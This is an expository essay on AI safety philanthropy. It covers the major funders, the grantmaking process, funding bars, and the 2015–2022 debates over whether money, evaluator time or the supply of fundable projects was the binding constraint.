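# Funding surplus and grantmaker capacity in AI safety philanthropy

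## How AI safety grants are made and who makes them

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend or because people misuse it. Companies and governments pay for part of this work. Much of the rest is done by research institutes, training programmes, think tanks and campaign groups that depend on grants from a small number of very wealthy donors. Those donors rarely choose the recipients themselves. They rely on grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants to the funder, the institution that pays. There were perhaps a few dozen grantmakers worldwide in early 2026.

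Since about 2015, people in AI safety have disagreed about what limits the field's philanthropy. At times they complained that there was more money than good projects, and at other times that good projects went unfunded. Throughout, some argued that too few people could tell good projects from bad ones. The effect of another million dollars depends on which of these limits applies, and that depends on how grants are made.

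### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Good Ventures is still its main source of money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including a little more than $200 million from other donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory whose figures are often best guesses from public information, attributes about $400 million of AI safety giving in 2025 to Coefficient, roughly 70% of the total from the funders it lists.

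Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly directs other donors' money. It advises donors who give more than $1 million a year on which grants to make and runs pooled funds, including a Frontier AI Fund, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of outside evaluators it calls Recommenders. Twelve of them took part in the 2025 round, which produced recommendations totaling $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

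The Long-Term Future Fund made relatively small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. Its name reflects "longtermist" grantmaking, an older budget category that grouped AI risk with biosecurity and related community building. The fund closed in the summer of 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a new team.

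The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it collapsed with the exchange that November.

### From application to renewal

An imaginary group of four researchers wants $1 million to study whether AI models conceal their reasoning. The group might answer an open call from Coefficient Giving, but more often an investigator, Coefficient's word for the grantmaker in charge of a case, contacts the group first. They talk, and if the investigator likes the idea, a short write-up goes to a manager or another senior colleague, who can reject the proposal. Coefficient holds this review early so that it asks researchers for detailed plans only when they have a good chance of getting a grant.

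Next, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator asks what the group would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and what the group would do with more or less money than it requested. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time, though complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The investigator then sends a fuller case to senior staff, who generally decide within a week or two. Coefficient has since simplified this process. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator, and that staff approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

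Coefficient generally sends a recommendation to Good Ventures or another partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out legal checks and pays the group. The decision has effectively been made by then, since more than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient's leadership has conditionally approved have been paid. In 2024 the median wait at this stage was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities abroad.

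After payment, the investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months. If the group wants more funding as the grant nears its end, a new investigation begins. This can be quicker than the first because the investigator now has results to review, but it still takes staff time.

So money moves at one step in this sequence, and nearly every other step takes up the time of grantmakers and their managers. Old grants also create new work, because a funder that makes 200 two-year grants every year will face up to 200 renewal decisions a year from the third year on, as well as having to assess new applicants. The work of making a grant grows far more slowly than its size. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation named Resolution, is about 4,600 times the average grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made in the year to March 2023, but nobody spends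 4,600 times as long on it. A funder's vetting capacity, meaning the number and size of grants its staff can judge properly in a given time, therefore looks very different when measured in dollars than in number of grants.

Judging grants is hard to reduce to a checklist, though funders do use lists of questions. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* gives questions its staff try to answer early in an investigation, including how competent the key people are, what track record this kind of work has, and what would happen without the grant. The last question matters because a grant achieves little if another funder would have paid anyway. Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members regard the opportunity as exceptional, and its report to donors includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its results.

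### Passive and active grantmaking

In passive grantmaking, grantmakers judge the proposals they receive. For example, a doctoral student in physics might ask for a four-month stipend to move into AI safety, and a fund manager decides whether to fund it. In active grantmaking, grantmakers first identify a gap. They might conclude that a certain institute should exist, draft a plan for it, and look for someone to run it.

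In a request for proposals, the funder chooses the topics and waits for applicants to come forward. Open Philanthropy (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical research in 21 areas that its staff had chosen in advance, and applicants needed only a 300-word expression of interest to begin.

Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself because, according to Berger's letter, many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or, in effect, incubated an organisation. Berger says that helping to create new grantees is "far more labor intensive per dollar moved at the beginning" than giving more to existing ones, although what those organisations are later able to do can justify the extra work.

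EA Funds argues for keeping applications open because they bring in projects that nobody thought to ask for. It says a funder who starts from a view of what should exist does well with ideas that somebody already has in mind. The arguments for both approaches seem sound, but reading applications and recruiting founders take up the same few people's time.

### The funding bar and the marginal dollar

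A funder that cannot pay for everything needs a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. Funders seldom put a number on it, but the Long-Term Future Fund did. One fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. In 2023 the fund reported that this threshold had been 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, when donations were unusually low and applications unusually good.

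The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Managers mostly tried to estimate how likely an application was to reach the threshold, and they saved time by scoring obvious cases less carefully, since more precision would not have changed the outcome. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a project is twice as good as one that scored 2.

Coefficient applies the same idea across whole causes. In principle, an additional dollar should do about as much good in any of its funds, and if it would do more in one, Coefficient should move money there until the difference disappears.

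A new donation, or marginal dollar, goes to projects that would otherwise have fallen below a fund's bar. A fund's record instead reflects its average dollar, the total good it has done divided by its total spending. The Long-Term Future Fund illustrated the difference by inventing representative grants for different six-month budgets. With only $100,000, it would still have paid $40,000 for four months of a vital senior contractor's work at a leading AI safety institution. With $10 million, it might also have paid $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers did not think was particularly impactful.

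Between those extremes, project quality declines more gradually as funding grows. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists fictionalised grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or refused. In it, the fund's managers expected extra money to buy projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

The exercise also assumed a fixed supply of applications. The managers added that with $10 million they might have designed their own projects instead of funding lower-ranked applications. The value of an additional dollar therefore depends partly on whether anyone has time to find a better use for it.

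### What technical and policy grants buy

Technical alignment work is research on making AI systems behave as intended and checking that they do. Grants pay for researchers and for compute, the time on specialised chips needed for experiments with AI models. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's sample grants was $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to spend a year on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and salaries high enough to compete for top talent.

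Policy work, which many people call AI governance, is research, advice and advocacy meant to change what governments and companies do about AI. Its funding mostly pays for people, such as analysts who work out what a rule should require, advisers who explain it to officials, and advocates who press for its adoption. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations included about $1 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, a large American think tank, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The Long-Term Future Fund's sample list includes a much smaller example, $2,500 for a legally trained researcher to spend two weeks writing about how antitrust law affects cooperation between AI developers on safety.

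The types of AI safety grant overlap. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals accepted training and mentorship programmes, whose graduates may go on to work in a laboratory or a ministry. Funders often have to collect written reports on grants that involve lobbying, though Coefficient does not ask for them by default on other grants.

### Three possible shortages

Grantmaking can run short of money, vetting capacity or absorptive capacity, and each shortage has different signs. Absorptive capacity is how much new money organisations and people can put to good use in a given time.

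| What is scarce | What happens to good projects | What another $1 million does | What another grantmaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grantmakers examine them, like them and refuse them; the funding bar rises | Pays for projects that staff have already judged | Finds more projects that the funder cannot afford |
| Vetting capacity | They wait in a queue or receive a refusal without a proper look | Sits unspent or goes to a grantee the staff already know | Turns waiting proposals into grants |
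| Absorptive capacity | Few new ones appear; existing grantees have money but cannot fill posts | Pushes up salaries or pays for weaker projects; the bar falls | Helps mainly by recruiting founders and designing projects |

People in the field speak of a funding overhang when money is plentiful but those able to carry out good projects are scarce, though writers have disagreed about how to define the term.

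Applicants can't easily tell a shortage of money from a shortage of vetting, because sound projects are rejected in both cases. Telling them apart requires looking at the funder's bank balance and its backlog of applications. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund closely fit the first row of the table because it had scored the applications, raised its funding threshold, and could list the grants it would make with more money.

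Coefficient's 2026 announcement points to both vetting and absorptive capacity as constraints. It named staff time as the main thing preventing Coefficient from increasing its impact, which points to vetting, but it also said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, which points to absorptive capacity. EA Funds fell on the side of absorptive capacity, arguing that the field lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, doubted in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions well. He put more weight on the field's ability to notice important considerations that others had underrated and to act on them, and a funder could double its staff without gaining much of that ability.

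These shortages also worsen one another. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers predicted that many of them would quit if their budget fell to $100,000 for six months, so a lack of money would also have caused a lack of vetting. Small grants can help ease these shortages. EA Funds observed that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and an organisation that can use $5 million in three years may have to start with such a grant.

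## 2015 to 2020: the first argument that vetting was the bottleneck

Around 2012, effective altruism was short of money. The movement tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and many of AI safety's early donors and grantees came from it. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity. In its *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he recalled starting there on about £15,000 a year.

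By 2015 Todd thought the problem had reversed. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, he argued that most of the causes the movement supported already lacked skilled people more than money, and that the imbalance would probably grow over the next two to five years. One reason was that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. A 5% return on that sum would provide $400 million a year, and spending down the principal over 40 years would add $200 million a year, whereas Open Philanthropy was then giving tens of millions. Todd also expected the movement's ordinary donors, many of them new to well-paid careers, to give about ten times as much within a couple of years. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable researchers and founders by as much.

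Todd defined a cause as short of a kind of talent if hiring one more such person would achieve much more than donating that person's salary. AI safety research seemed to fit this definition. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants and might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it judged that this addition would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd doubted that higher salaries would help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. He also reported that some funders doubted the research could make progress at all. That is a different problem from a talent shortage, because more applicants would not have persuaded those funders until somebody showed results.

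Vetting was already part of Todd's explanation. Even if the money attracted newcomers, he wrote, it would take time to check their skills and "come to trust them enough to fund them".

### Open Philanthropy stops growing

Open Philanthropy grew quickly at first. Its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it had recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million the year before, with little hiring. He thought it could "fairly easily" give more. Instead, its giving levelled off at roughly $200–300 million a year from 2017, counting its support for charities recommended by GiveWell. Todd later wrote for 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy held giving at that level for several years to evaluate its progress and build up staff before expanding again.

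Karnofsky's annual reviews put more weight on another reason, that Open Philanthropy had not settled how to divide its money between people alive today, animals and the long-term future. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky tentatively expected to recommend large sums for longtermist work but thought it "less shovel-ready" than the alternatives. A year later, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported a decision to keep more money in reserve until the priorities became clearer. Much of the money was therefore unspent because the priorities were unsettled, rather than because too few people were available to screen proposals. More research staff might have settled the priorities sooner.

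AI safety received a modest and uneven share. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million for it in 2016 and about $40 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research, which left about $3.5 million for everything else.

Hiring was also slow. When Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts in 2018, more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its mission, but it hired only five. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser described a résumé screen, three remote tests, an interview and then a three-month paid trial for 12 people. In most cases, the assessors could not tell whether someone suited the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but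 "our current ability to assess and deploy" it was weak.

The new analysts were to study past grants and the assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, so the episode is only indirect evidence about vetting new proposals. It does show that a funder with billions of dollars could not quickly turn able applicants into useful staff.

Open Philanthropy then put less emphasis on hiring. It made 311 grants in 2019 with a staff of more than 40, and Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that he did not plan to make hiring a major focus for the coming year. If Open Philanthropy had seen a shortage of evaluators as its main constraint, it would probably have made hiring a priority, although Muehlhauser had warned that the training materials new staff needed could take years to finish. Giving stayed above $200 million in 2020, and Karnofsky did not discuss how quickly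 to increase it until *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*.

### The 2019 post

In March 2019 Toon Alfrink, who ran a small AI safety education project, gave the complaint its name in a short essay, *EA is vetting-constrained*. He posted it anonymously at first because he did not want to endanger projects that depended on the funders he was criticising.

Alfrink's argument started from three observations. The movement had billions of dollars. It also had many talented people who wanted to work in it but could not find jobs. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, one of the two posts he was answering, describes going through 20 application processes. Finally, he estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire those people, and he knew at least five of the founders himself.

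Established organisations could not employ everyone who applied. New ones could take on many of the remaining applicants if they had funding, but funders mostly did not provide it. Alfrink considered two explanations. Grantmakers might have assessed the new organisations and found them too weak, or they might have had too few staff to assess them, and so refused, delayed, or gave the money to a group they already knew. He thought both were probably true but argued mainly for the second, and proposed to "scale up the vetting".

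As evidence, Alfrink described two unnamed applicants. A funder interviewed the first and then rejected it, explaining that the funder itself lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied heavily on references. The second approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it did not have the capacity to review the application properly. A vetting shortage would produce problems like these. But two anonymous cases can't show how common the problems were, and friends of struggling founders are likely to hear about the worst cases.

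His premises also don't fully support his conclusion. Most of the billions belonged to Open Philanthropy's backers, who were giving to many causes besides AI and had chosen to spend slowly. The rejected job applicants may have been capable without having the particular abilities that new organisations lacked, such as the ability to lead a research group. 80,000 Hours cleared up a similar confusion about its own slogan in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which explains that causes are short of specific skills and rarely of talent in general.

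### What the grantmakers answered

Alfrink had asked readers to prove him wrong, and several people with experience of grantmaking replied.

Claire Zabel, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought he was pointing in roughly the right direction. But she wrote that funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and each new one took more effort. Sometimes the case for a grant was confusing, or the staff did not know the people involved. Often somebody had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find a team. In other cases Open Philanthropy thought a project had the wrong aim, and the two sides had to talk until one changed its mind.

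Reading applications faster would only have meant rejecting the vague proposals sooner. Zabel wanted more experienced grantmakers who could also act as mentors, which is closer to active grantmaking than to clearing a backlog. This work also takes up grantmakers' time, so it is easy to mistake for vetting.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with both expertise and good judgement. When a new organisation proposes an ambitious AI alignment project, the grantmaker often lacks the background to assess it and asks an expert. A junior expert may hesitate to endorse a complicated plan, so the question goes to one of the few people with final authority, who are usually busy with other work. Hiring more staff at the funders would therefore help less than one might expect, because they would have to consult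 the same people.

Another reader objected that venture capitalists back companies without being leading experts in their industries, and that funders in the movement already relied heavily on the strength of the founders. The objection seems right for a conference or a training course, where the main uncertainty is whether the organisers can run it. It is weaker for a theoretical research agenda, since an excellent researcher can spend years on an idea that leads nowhere. Investors also get clearer feedback, because a company eventually makes money or doesn't.

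The experience of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that build up the effective altruism movement, fit poorly with Alfrink's argument. One of its managers had just run the fund's first open application round, received far fewer applications than expected, and had time to spare. The fund accepted about a quarter of the applications. The manager was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar and did not look into them further. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and investigating them did not change the manager's first impression. A year later, the manager said the fund was still receiving about 12 applications per round.

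The Meta Fund had money and available evaluators but still had too few good projects. Its manager attributed this to a lack of mentoring and active outreach, and added that other areas might differ. That caveat matters here because the fund did not mainly support AI safety. The result still counts against describing the whole movement as "vetting-constrained".

### How much vetting a standard requires

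One reader questioned whether a vetting shortage could be identified without first agreeing on the standard, since a funder that accepts anything needs no vetting and one with high enough standards will never have enough. A funder with overloaded evaluators can therefore either hire more of them or lower its standards. The reader leaned towards lowering standards, because worries about the movement's reputation were holding back new ideas. Alfrink also suspected that standards were too high.

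Lowering the bar may not save work. A funder with 100 applications might accept 25 and reject 50 at a glance, then spend 20 hours on each of the remaining 25, or 500 hours in total. If it lowers the bar, some of the doubtful cases become easy acceptances, but some of the easy rejections become doubtful. The workload falls only if fewer applications are near the new bar than were near the old one. Tolerating more mistakes on the doubtful cases saves time more reliably, and a funder can do that without changing its bar.

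How many mistakes a grantmaker should tolerate depends on the damage a bad grant can do. If the worst outcome is a wasted $30,000, making the grant may be cheaper than investigating it thoroughly. But some projects can do harm. Alfrink acknowledged that weak organisations might damage the movement's standing with governments and universities, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether achieving some AI policy goals would be good or bad. Zabel suspected that lowering Open Philanthropy's bar would be bad for the world, but said she could not easily explain why. Her view deserves some weight given what she had seen, but it did not resolve the central disagreement about standards.

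The same reader suggested that grantmakers defer to one another less. In Alfrink's second case, one overloaded funder in effect decided for four. Separate judgements would have given the applicant more chances, but they also make it more likely that someone funds a harmful project the others sensibly refused. This proposal, too, therefore depends on how often bad grants do real damage.

### Which parts of the claim held up

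Alfrink's criticism that funders stuck to safe bets was already becoming outdated. It was based on EA Funds' payouts from August 2018, and as someone pointed out in a reply, the two rounds since then had included less established projects. In its April 2019 report, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150, with about 73% of the money for individuals and the small projects they proposed. The fund ultimately paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to its payout record for that round.

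The fund's explanations of its grants fit Kulveit's account well. It backed one researcher partly because "multiple people we trust" had recommended him. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, doubted that a doctoral student's research direction would lead to much. He would not have recommended so large a grant, or perhaps any, without endorsements from alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted. The fund planned to have staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, judge the results of three $30,000 grants to independent researchers. The manager who recommended those three grants had co-founded a company with one of the recipients. The grants were not necessarily poor, but the fund could reach unproven people largely because somebody it trusted could vouch for them. An equally good applicant without such contacts presumably had a harder time.

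There were exceptions, such as Habryka's recommendation of $28,000 to give books to mathematics olympiad participants. He did not know the applicant and called the team "the weakest link in the argument", but he was comfortable recommending the grant because similar projects had succeeded and little could go wrong.

The fund was also short of time. Habryka noted in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups* that other commitments had left it unable to explain its grants in the same detail as before.

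The strongest support for Alfrink came from Open Philanthropy, which had trouble judging even the established organisations he had treated as easy to approve. These groups had received less scrutiny because they were established. A reply to Alfrink's post quoted Open Philanthropy's explanation for changing how it funded groups that build the effective altruism movement, including some focused on the long-term future. It was very unsure how large their grants should be, and felt it was not providing the "accountability, oversight and vetting" it would ideally like to. It also said that other donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had.

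The claim that lasted was narrower than the post's title. It was that experienced judgement was scarce and that good proposals could stall or fail without it. The evidence did not support Alfrink's hope that more evaluators would be enough to turn money and job applicants into good organisations, because many of the missing projects still needed someone to develop or lead them.

Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, when he saw many more new initiatives and even more unspent money. By then he also had a complaint about the quality of vetting. The Meta Fund had rejected one of his proposals without giving a reason, which left him guessing what it wanted. He suggested that funders train more grantmakers, make small first grants freely but for short periods, talk to each recipient after every period, and stop funding a project once they no longer believed in it.

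## 2021 to mid-2022: the claim that money exceeded fundable projects

Technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and so did the fortunes of effective altruism's donors. In July 2021, Benjamin Todd revisited his 2015 argument about money and people and tried to measure both. He had wondered for a couple of years whether the number of people was catching up with the money. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he concluded that money had again grown faster, and that the "funding overhang" was larger in absolute terms than in 2015. He warned that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head.

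### What Todd counted

Todd estimated that $46.1 billion was committed to the movement's causes and thought he could easily be wrong by $10 billion. Good Ventures and the founders of FTX accounted for 85% of the total. Forbes estimated Dustin Moskovitz's wealth at $25 billion, and Todd counted 90% of that, or $22.5 billion, for Good Ventures. He counted another $16.5 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried and the other founders of FTX, because investors had just valued the exchange at $18 billion. The remaining $7.1 billion came from GiveWell's other donors, cryptocurrency investors and people who had pledged part of their wealth or income.

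Little of this was cash. FTX's founders owned most of the exchange, so trying to sell a large stake would probably have crashed the price. Todd noted that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. The founders were still giving only millions of dollars a year.

The movement's donors together gave about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the money committed. Todd had calculated the $420 million in early 2020, mostly from Open Philanthropy's grants of 2017 to 2019, so the percentage compares older giving with wealth near the top of a boom. Giving had grown by about 21% a year since 2015, but the committed money had grown by about 37% a year.

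Todd estimated the size of the movement from a survey and a guess at how many members had answered it. His estimate was about 7,400 active members, some 2,600 of them strongly committed. In the comments on the forum version of *Is effective altruism growing?*, he corrected a mistake by noting that the larger figure included people who had rated their own engagement at only 3 out of 5. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of active members had not grown in 2020.

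### The surplus, worked through

To show what an overhang meant, Todd used round numbers that he called "semi-made-up". He compared the income that the movement's wealth could produce each year with the cost of employing the members who needed a salary from its donors:

annual surplus = (wealth × payout rate) − (people × share employed × cost per person)

In 2015 the movement had about $10 billion, which would provide $200 million a year at a 2% payout rate. If donors employed 750 people (30% of 2,500) at $100,000 each, they would spend $75 million and have $125 million left. In 2021 the movement had about $50 billion, which would provide $1 billion a year at the same rate. Employing 2,250 people (30% of 7,500) at the same salary would cost $225 million and leave $775 million.

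Part of that increase is due to scale. If the money and the number of people had both tripled, the surplus would also have tripled, to $375 million, with no more money per person than before. The remaining $400 million of the increase came from money growing faster than the number of people.

Todd chose 2% because a fund invested mainly in shares can usually pay out that much each year forever without shrinking after inflation. He added that donors might instead spend the money over the 30 years of a typical career, which would allow 3 to 4% a year. The table shows the surplus at different spending rates, and the 2021 figure without the $16.5 billion from FTX.

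| Payout rate | 2015, $10 billion | 2021, $50 billion | 2021 without FTX, $33.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25 million | $275 million | $110 million |
| 2% | $125 million | $775 million | $445 million |
| 3% | $225 million | $1,275 million | $780 million |
| 4% | $325 million | $1,775 million | $1,115 million |

The surplus remains after both changes. It disappears only if the payout rate falls below 0.45% with FTX included, or below about 0.67% without it. Its size is much less certain. At a 2% payout rate, excluding FTX removes more than two-fifths of the surplus, and rounding $46.1 billion up to $50 billion had alone added $78 million a year.

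The assumption that salaries are the only useful expense matters more. Donors were already giving $420 million a year, nearly twice the hypothetical wage bill, much of it for things like malaria nets. Substituting that giving for the wage bill in the formula reduces the 2021 surplus to $580 million, or $250 million without FTX. Donors could also have employed more than 30% of the members. Paying all 7,500 would have cost $750 million, $80 million more than the movement's 2% income without FTX.

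Todd also made a weaker comparison, between the value of the movement's labour and its almost $50 billion in money. He valued each member's remaining career at $1–10 million, which made the labour worth between $7.4 billion and $74 billion in total, with a central guess of about $20 billion. He thought the labour was probably worth less than the money, but his range extends well above $50 billion, so the comparison is inconclusive.

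### Why not pay people more?

Employers with plenty of money and too few staff would normally be expected to raise wages, and several commenters asked why the movement's organisations didn't. Todd answered that very high salaries would look bad for charities, and that the most committed people cared little about pay. He guessed that doubling salaries would attract only about 10% more labour.

He gave the example of an organisation that has ten staff, pays each $100,000, and gets $1 million of value from each. It spends $1 million to produce $10 million, a net gain of $9 million. If it doubles everyone's pay to attract one more person, it spends $2.2 million to produce $11 million, and the net gain falls to $8.8 million. If a 20% rise is enough to attract that person, it spends $1.32 million and the net gain rises to almost $9.7 million. The extra hire breaks even at a pay rise of about 80%.

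The answer depends on how strongly people respond to pay, which nobody in the exchange had measured. Todd said salary had probably decided fewer than 20% of the cases in which 80,000 Hours competed with other organisations for staff. One commenter replied that most members did not behave as if they were indifferent to money, because people who were would give away far more of it and hardly consider pay when choosing jobs. That seems a fair objection to the 10% guess. Still, higher pay works best where an employer can recognise a good candidate quickly, and the jobs Todd was most worried about required a lot of trust.

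He described shortages of people who could think up large projects, people who could run them, and grantmakers who could evaluate them. One more grantmaker or founder could "easily unlock millions of dollars of grants", he wrote, and he would typically choose such a person over a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. But Todd estimated that there were only about 240 junior and supporting openings a year for perhaps 1,000 people at the start of their careers. Those jobs exist only once somebody has set up a project, which helps explain why Alfrink could see so many rejected applicants in a movement with so much money.

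### How much of the surplus belonged to AI safety

Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, August 2021) estimates how the movement's 2019 spending was divided among all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Potential risks from AI received about $40 million of the $416 million total, or 10%, and about 430 highly engaged people worked on them. Todd valued a year of each person's work at $100,000, though he said this figure could easily be off by a factor of ten. On that basis he put AI's labour at $43 million and called the field "balanced". Biosecurity had far more money per person, with $41 million and 96 people.

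These numbers describe spending, whereas the overhang was about money held. A comment under Todd's July post helps estimate AI's share of the money held, reporting that Alexander Berger expected Open Philanthropy's money to be split about equally between longtermist work and global health and wellbeing. At 2% a year, half of Good Ventures' $22.5 billion yields $225 million annually for all longtermist causes. AI received about 43% of the spending on catastrophic risks and other long-term work in 2019, and the same share of $225 million is about $96 million.

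By this rough estimate, AI safety could have spent more than twice its 2019 total without FTX's money. But the extra spending would have been about $56 million a year, less than two grants the size of the one Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017. If all of FTX's $16.5 billion had gone to longtermist causes in the same proportions, AI's share would have been about $237 million a year. The claim of a very large surplus in AI safety therefore depended much more on FTX than the claim about the whole movement did.

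*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 post about a later funding shortage, reported that alignment grantmakers had generally been able to fund every person and project they found promising, with money left over. The hard part had been turning extra money into new researchers. Todd gave one reason in a note to his July post. AI safety had no existing profession to hire from, whereas donors could spend on biosecurity fairly quickly because conventional biosecurity experts already existed.

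### What alignment research lacked besides money

The 2021 online essay *How to turn money into AI safety?* held that there were enough talented people and examined what prevented them from becoming paid researchers.

A newcomer first needed training, but few universities taught the subject. The author suggested writing course materials and expanding programmes at existing research organisations, where people could spend two to five years producing work that was mainly their own. That work would also show funders what they could do. They then needed a research group to join, but there were only a few and each took few people. Founders of a new group needed what the author called "cred" (credentials, earlier work and a good reputation among experts) before they could get their first grant.

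Money could not easily speed this up because each new recruit needed supervision from somebody who already had the knowledge and the trust. If a field has 50 such people and each can train one more every two years, it will have 100 after two years and 200 after four. A larger budget will not change that unless it also speeds up training. The same limit applied to funders, whose new grantmakers also needed supervision. The author therefore urged established organisations to start growing before the need became urgent.

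The essay also described how vetting could be better. A grantmaker might have a long conversation with an applicant every day for a week, instead of a one-hour interview, or spend four days working through a proposal and return with suggestions. After the grant, somebody trustworthy would check on the work every week and help if it went wrong. Unknown applicants would have a better chance because funders would rely less on reputation. But if each case took 40 hours, a grantmaker with 1,600 working hours a year could assess only 40 applicants, even without follow-up.

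The author suspected that lowering standards might cost less for small grants. A funder can afford many risky bets if they don't all fail for the same reason and a quick check can distinguish genuine applicants from frauds. The author recommended that founders without a reputation choose projects whose results anyone could verify. The essay's example was the EA Hotel, which housed people working on the movement's causes and where the author was staying. A funder could confirm from a few photographs that it existed and was full.

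John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that the deeper obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to frame the alignment problem, so nobody could write the right textbook or say which skills a training programme should teach. In his view, existing organisations could not absorb many more people because they didn't understand the problem well enough to divide it into parts. If donors gave large sums anyway, he expected applicants to focus on impressing whoever made the funding decisions.

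Another commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody knew which approach would work, many people should try different ones, without needing a standard textbook or a famous supervisor. Scarce money might also make applicants more eager to please, because they learn from every rejection to guess what grantmakers want. Wentworth agreed that funding many small teams made sense on a small scale and could probably still expand, but he expected it to stop working with much larger sums.

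This disagreement affects how much funders could have gained from better vetting. Longer investigations help when a good evaluator could recognise a good project with enough time. If Wentworth was right, even the best evaluators would often have been unsure what to look for.

### Todd withdraws the word "overhang"

In an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that his term "funding overhang" made it sound easy to get funding, just as his earlier talk of "talent constraints" had made it sound easy to get a job. Funders were holding out for longtermist projects that might be ten or more times as effective as something like clean-energy research, which already received about $35 billion a year and where they could have spent the money quickly. A funder with billions of dollars could therefore still turn down a useful project.

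In July 2022 Todd asked people to stop using the term "overhang", which suggests there is a correct amount of money and anything beyond it is useless. Todd thought extra money always helped, though each addition helped less. He preferred to talk about the funding bar, which donors should ideally set by looking at every opportunity they expect over the coming decades. The bar falls when donors become richer and rises when they become poorer or discover better projects.

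Todd had illustrated this in late 2021 with invented numbers. In his example, the first $1 billion spent on problems like alignment does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 and the next $100 billion does 10. Donors with $10 billion can fund all of the first group and $9 billion of the second. Their average dollar does 190 units of good, but their last dollar does only 100, so they reject a project that would do 50 units per dollar. If donors have another $10 billion, $1 billion goes to the remaining projects that do 100 units per dollar and $9 billion to projects that do 10. The new money does an average of 19 units per dollar, a tenth of the old average, and the project that would do 50 now gets a grant.

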